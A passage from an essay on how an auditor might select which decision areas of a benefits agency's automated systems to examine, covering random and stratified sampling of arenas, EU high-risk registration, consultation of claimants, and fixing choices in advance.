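The length of the list depends on how finely someone divides the decisions. If the agency lists each of the three arenas with a sign-off separately for housing, disability and child benefits, the list has nine arenas with a sign-off and five without. The equal-weight average then rises from 58.75 to about 72 percent, although nobody has gained any influence. The auditor needs a rule for dividing decisions, and someone other than the agency should write it.

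European registration could supply part of such a list, because it covers both high-risk systems and those their suppliers have judged exempt. Auditors could sample both groups and check whether the exempt systems really have little effect on decisions. They would still miss systems outside the eight areas and any that a supplier had failed to register.

With a complete list, the auditor could draw arenas at random. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight, and they would give the following results:

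| Arenas with a sign-off in the draw | Number of possible draws | Reported rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 40 percent |
| One | 30 | 57 percent |
| Two | 15 | 73 percent |
| Three | 1 | 90 percent |

More than half of the draws come within about two points of the true average, and only one repeats the mistake of including only arenas with a sign-off. But 26 of the 56 draws are off by 14 points or more. The auditor could do better by drawing separately from arenas with and without a sign-off, then weighting the results by the number of arenas in each group. This gives the exact average in the invented agency only because the rates within each group are identical.

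Drawing three of the eight arenas at random also leaves out any given arena five times in eight. Claimants would reasonably object if the audit skipped the decision to stop payments, which may matter more to them than the other seven arenas together. The auditor could always include that arena and draw the others at random, as long as he did not treat it as typical of the rest. The extra arena would cost money, because someone has to reconstruct its decisions and find out what officials wanted before they saw the system's output.

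Affected people could help choose the arenas. Claimants know which delays and unexplained letters cause them trouble, and they might name matters that the agency regards as routine administration. Domhoff's complaint that Dahl never asked informed people in New Haven which issues mattered applies here too. But people cannot name a ranking they have never heard of, as New York's job applicants show, and they are likely to name arenas where something went wrong. Their suggestions are therefore more useful for adding arenas to the list than as a representative sample of it.

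Another limit is that open consultations mostly reach people who already follow the subject, as the European Commission's 2025 consultation on high-risk AI shows. Of 547 responses, 150 came from companies and 56 from civil society organizations. The largest groups among the 138 people who responded as individuals were independent experts, suppliers of AI systems and academics. About 20 percent of respondents wanted to add to or extend the list of high-risk uses, and some pointed to gaps in its coverage of social housing, tenant screening and debt collection. The Commission marked several of these for monitoring. An auditor who wanted to hear from ordinary claimants would have to seek them out, and perhaps pay them for their time.

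Finally, the auditor could choose the arenas, the definition of prevailing, and the weights before he sees any results, so that he could not adjust them to suit his conclusion. This would not improve a bad choice, and an agency that learned the choice early could add staff or sign-offs in those arenas just before the audit. The auditor could prevent this by publishing the rule for drawing arenas in advance but drawing them only when the audit begins, using records from before that date.

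Fixing the choice of arenas in advance also makes it harder to investigate unexpected findings. If the auditor discovers halfway through that a new system has started selecting which claimants get a telephone call, he should be free to study it. He would need to report that result separately because he chose the arena after learning something about it. In later audits, he could keep some of the original arenas for comparison and draw others from an updated list, but each audit would then cost more or cover fewer of the original arenas.
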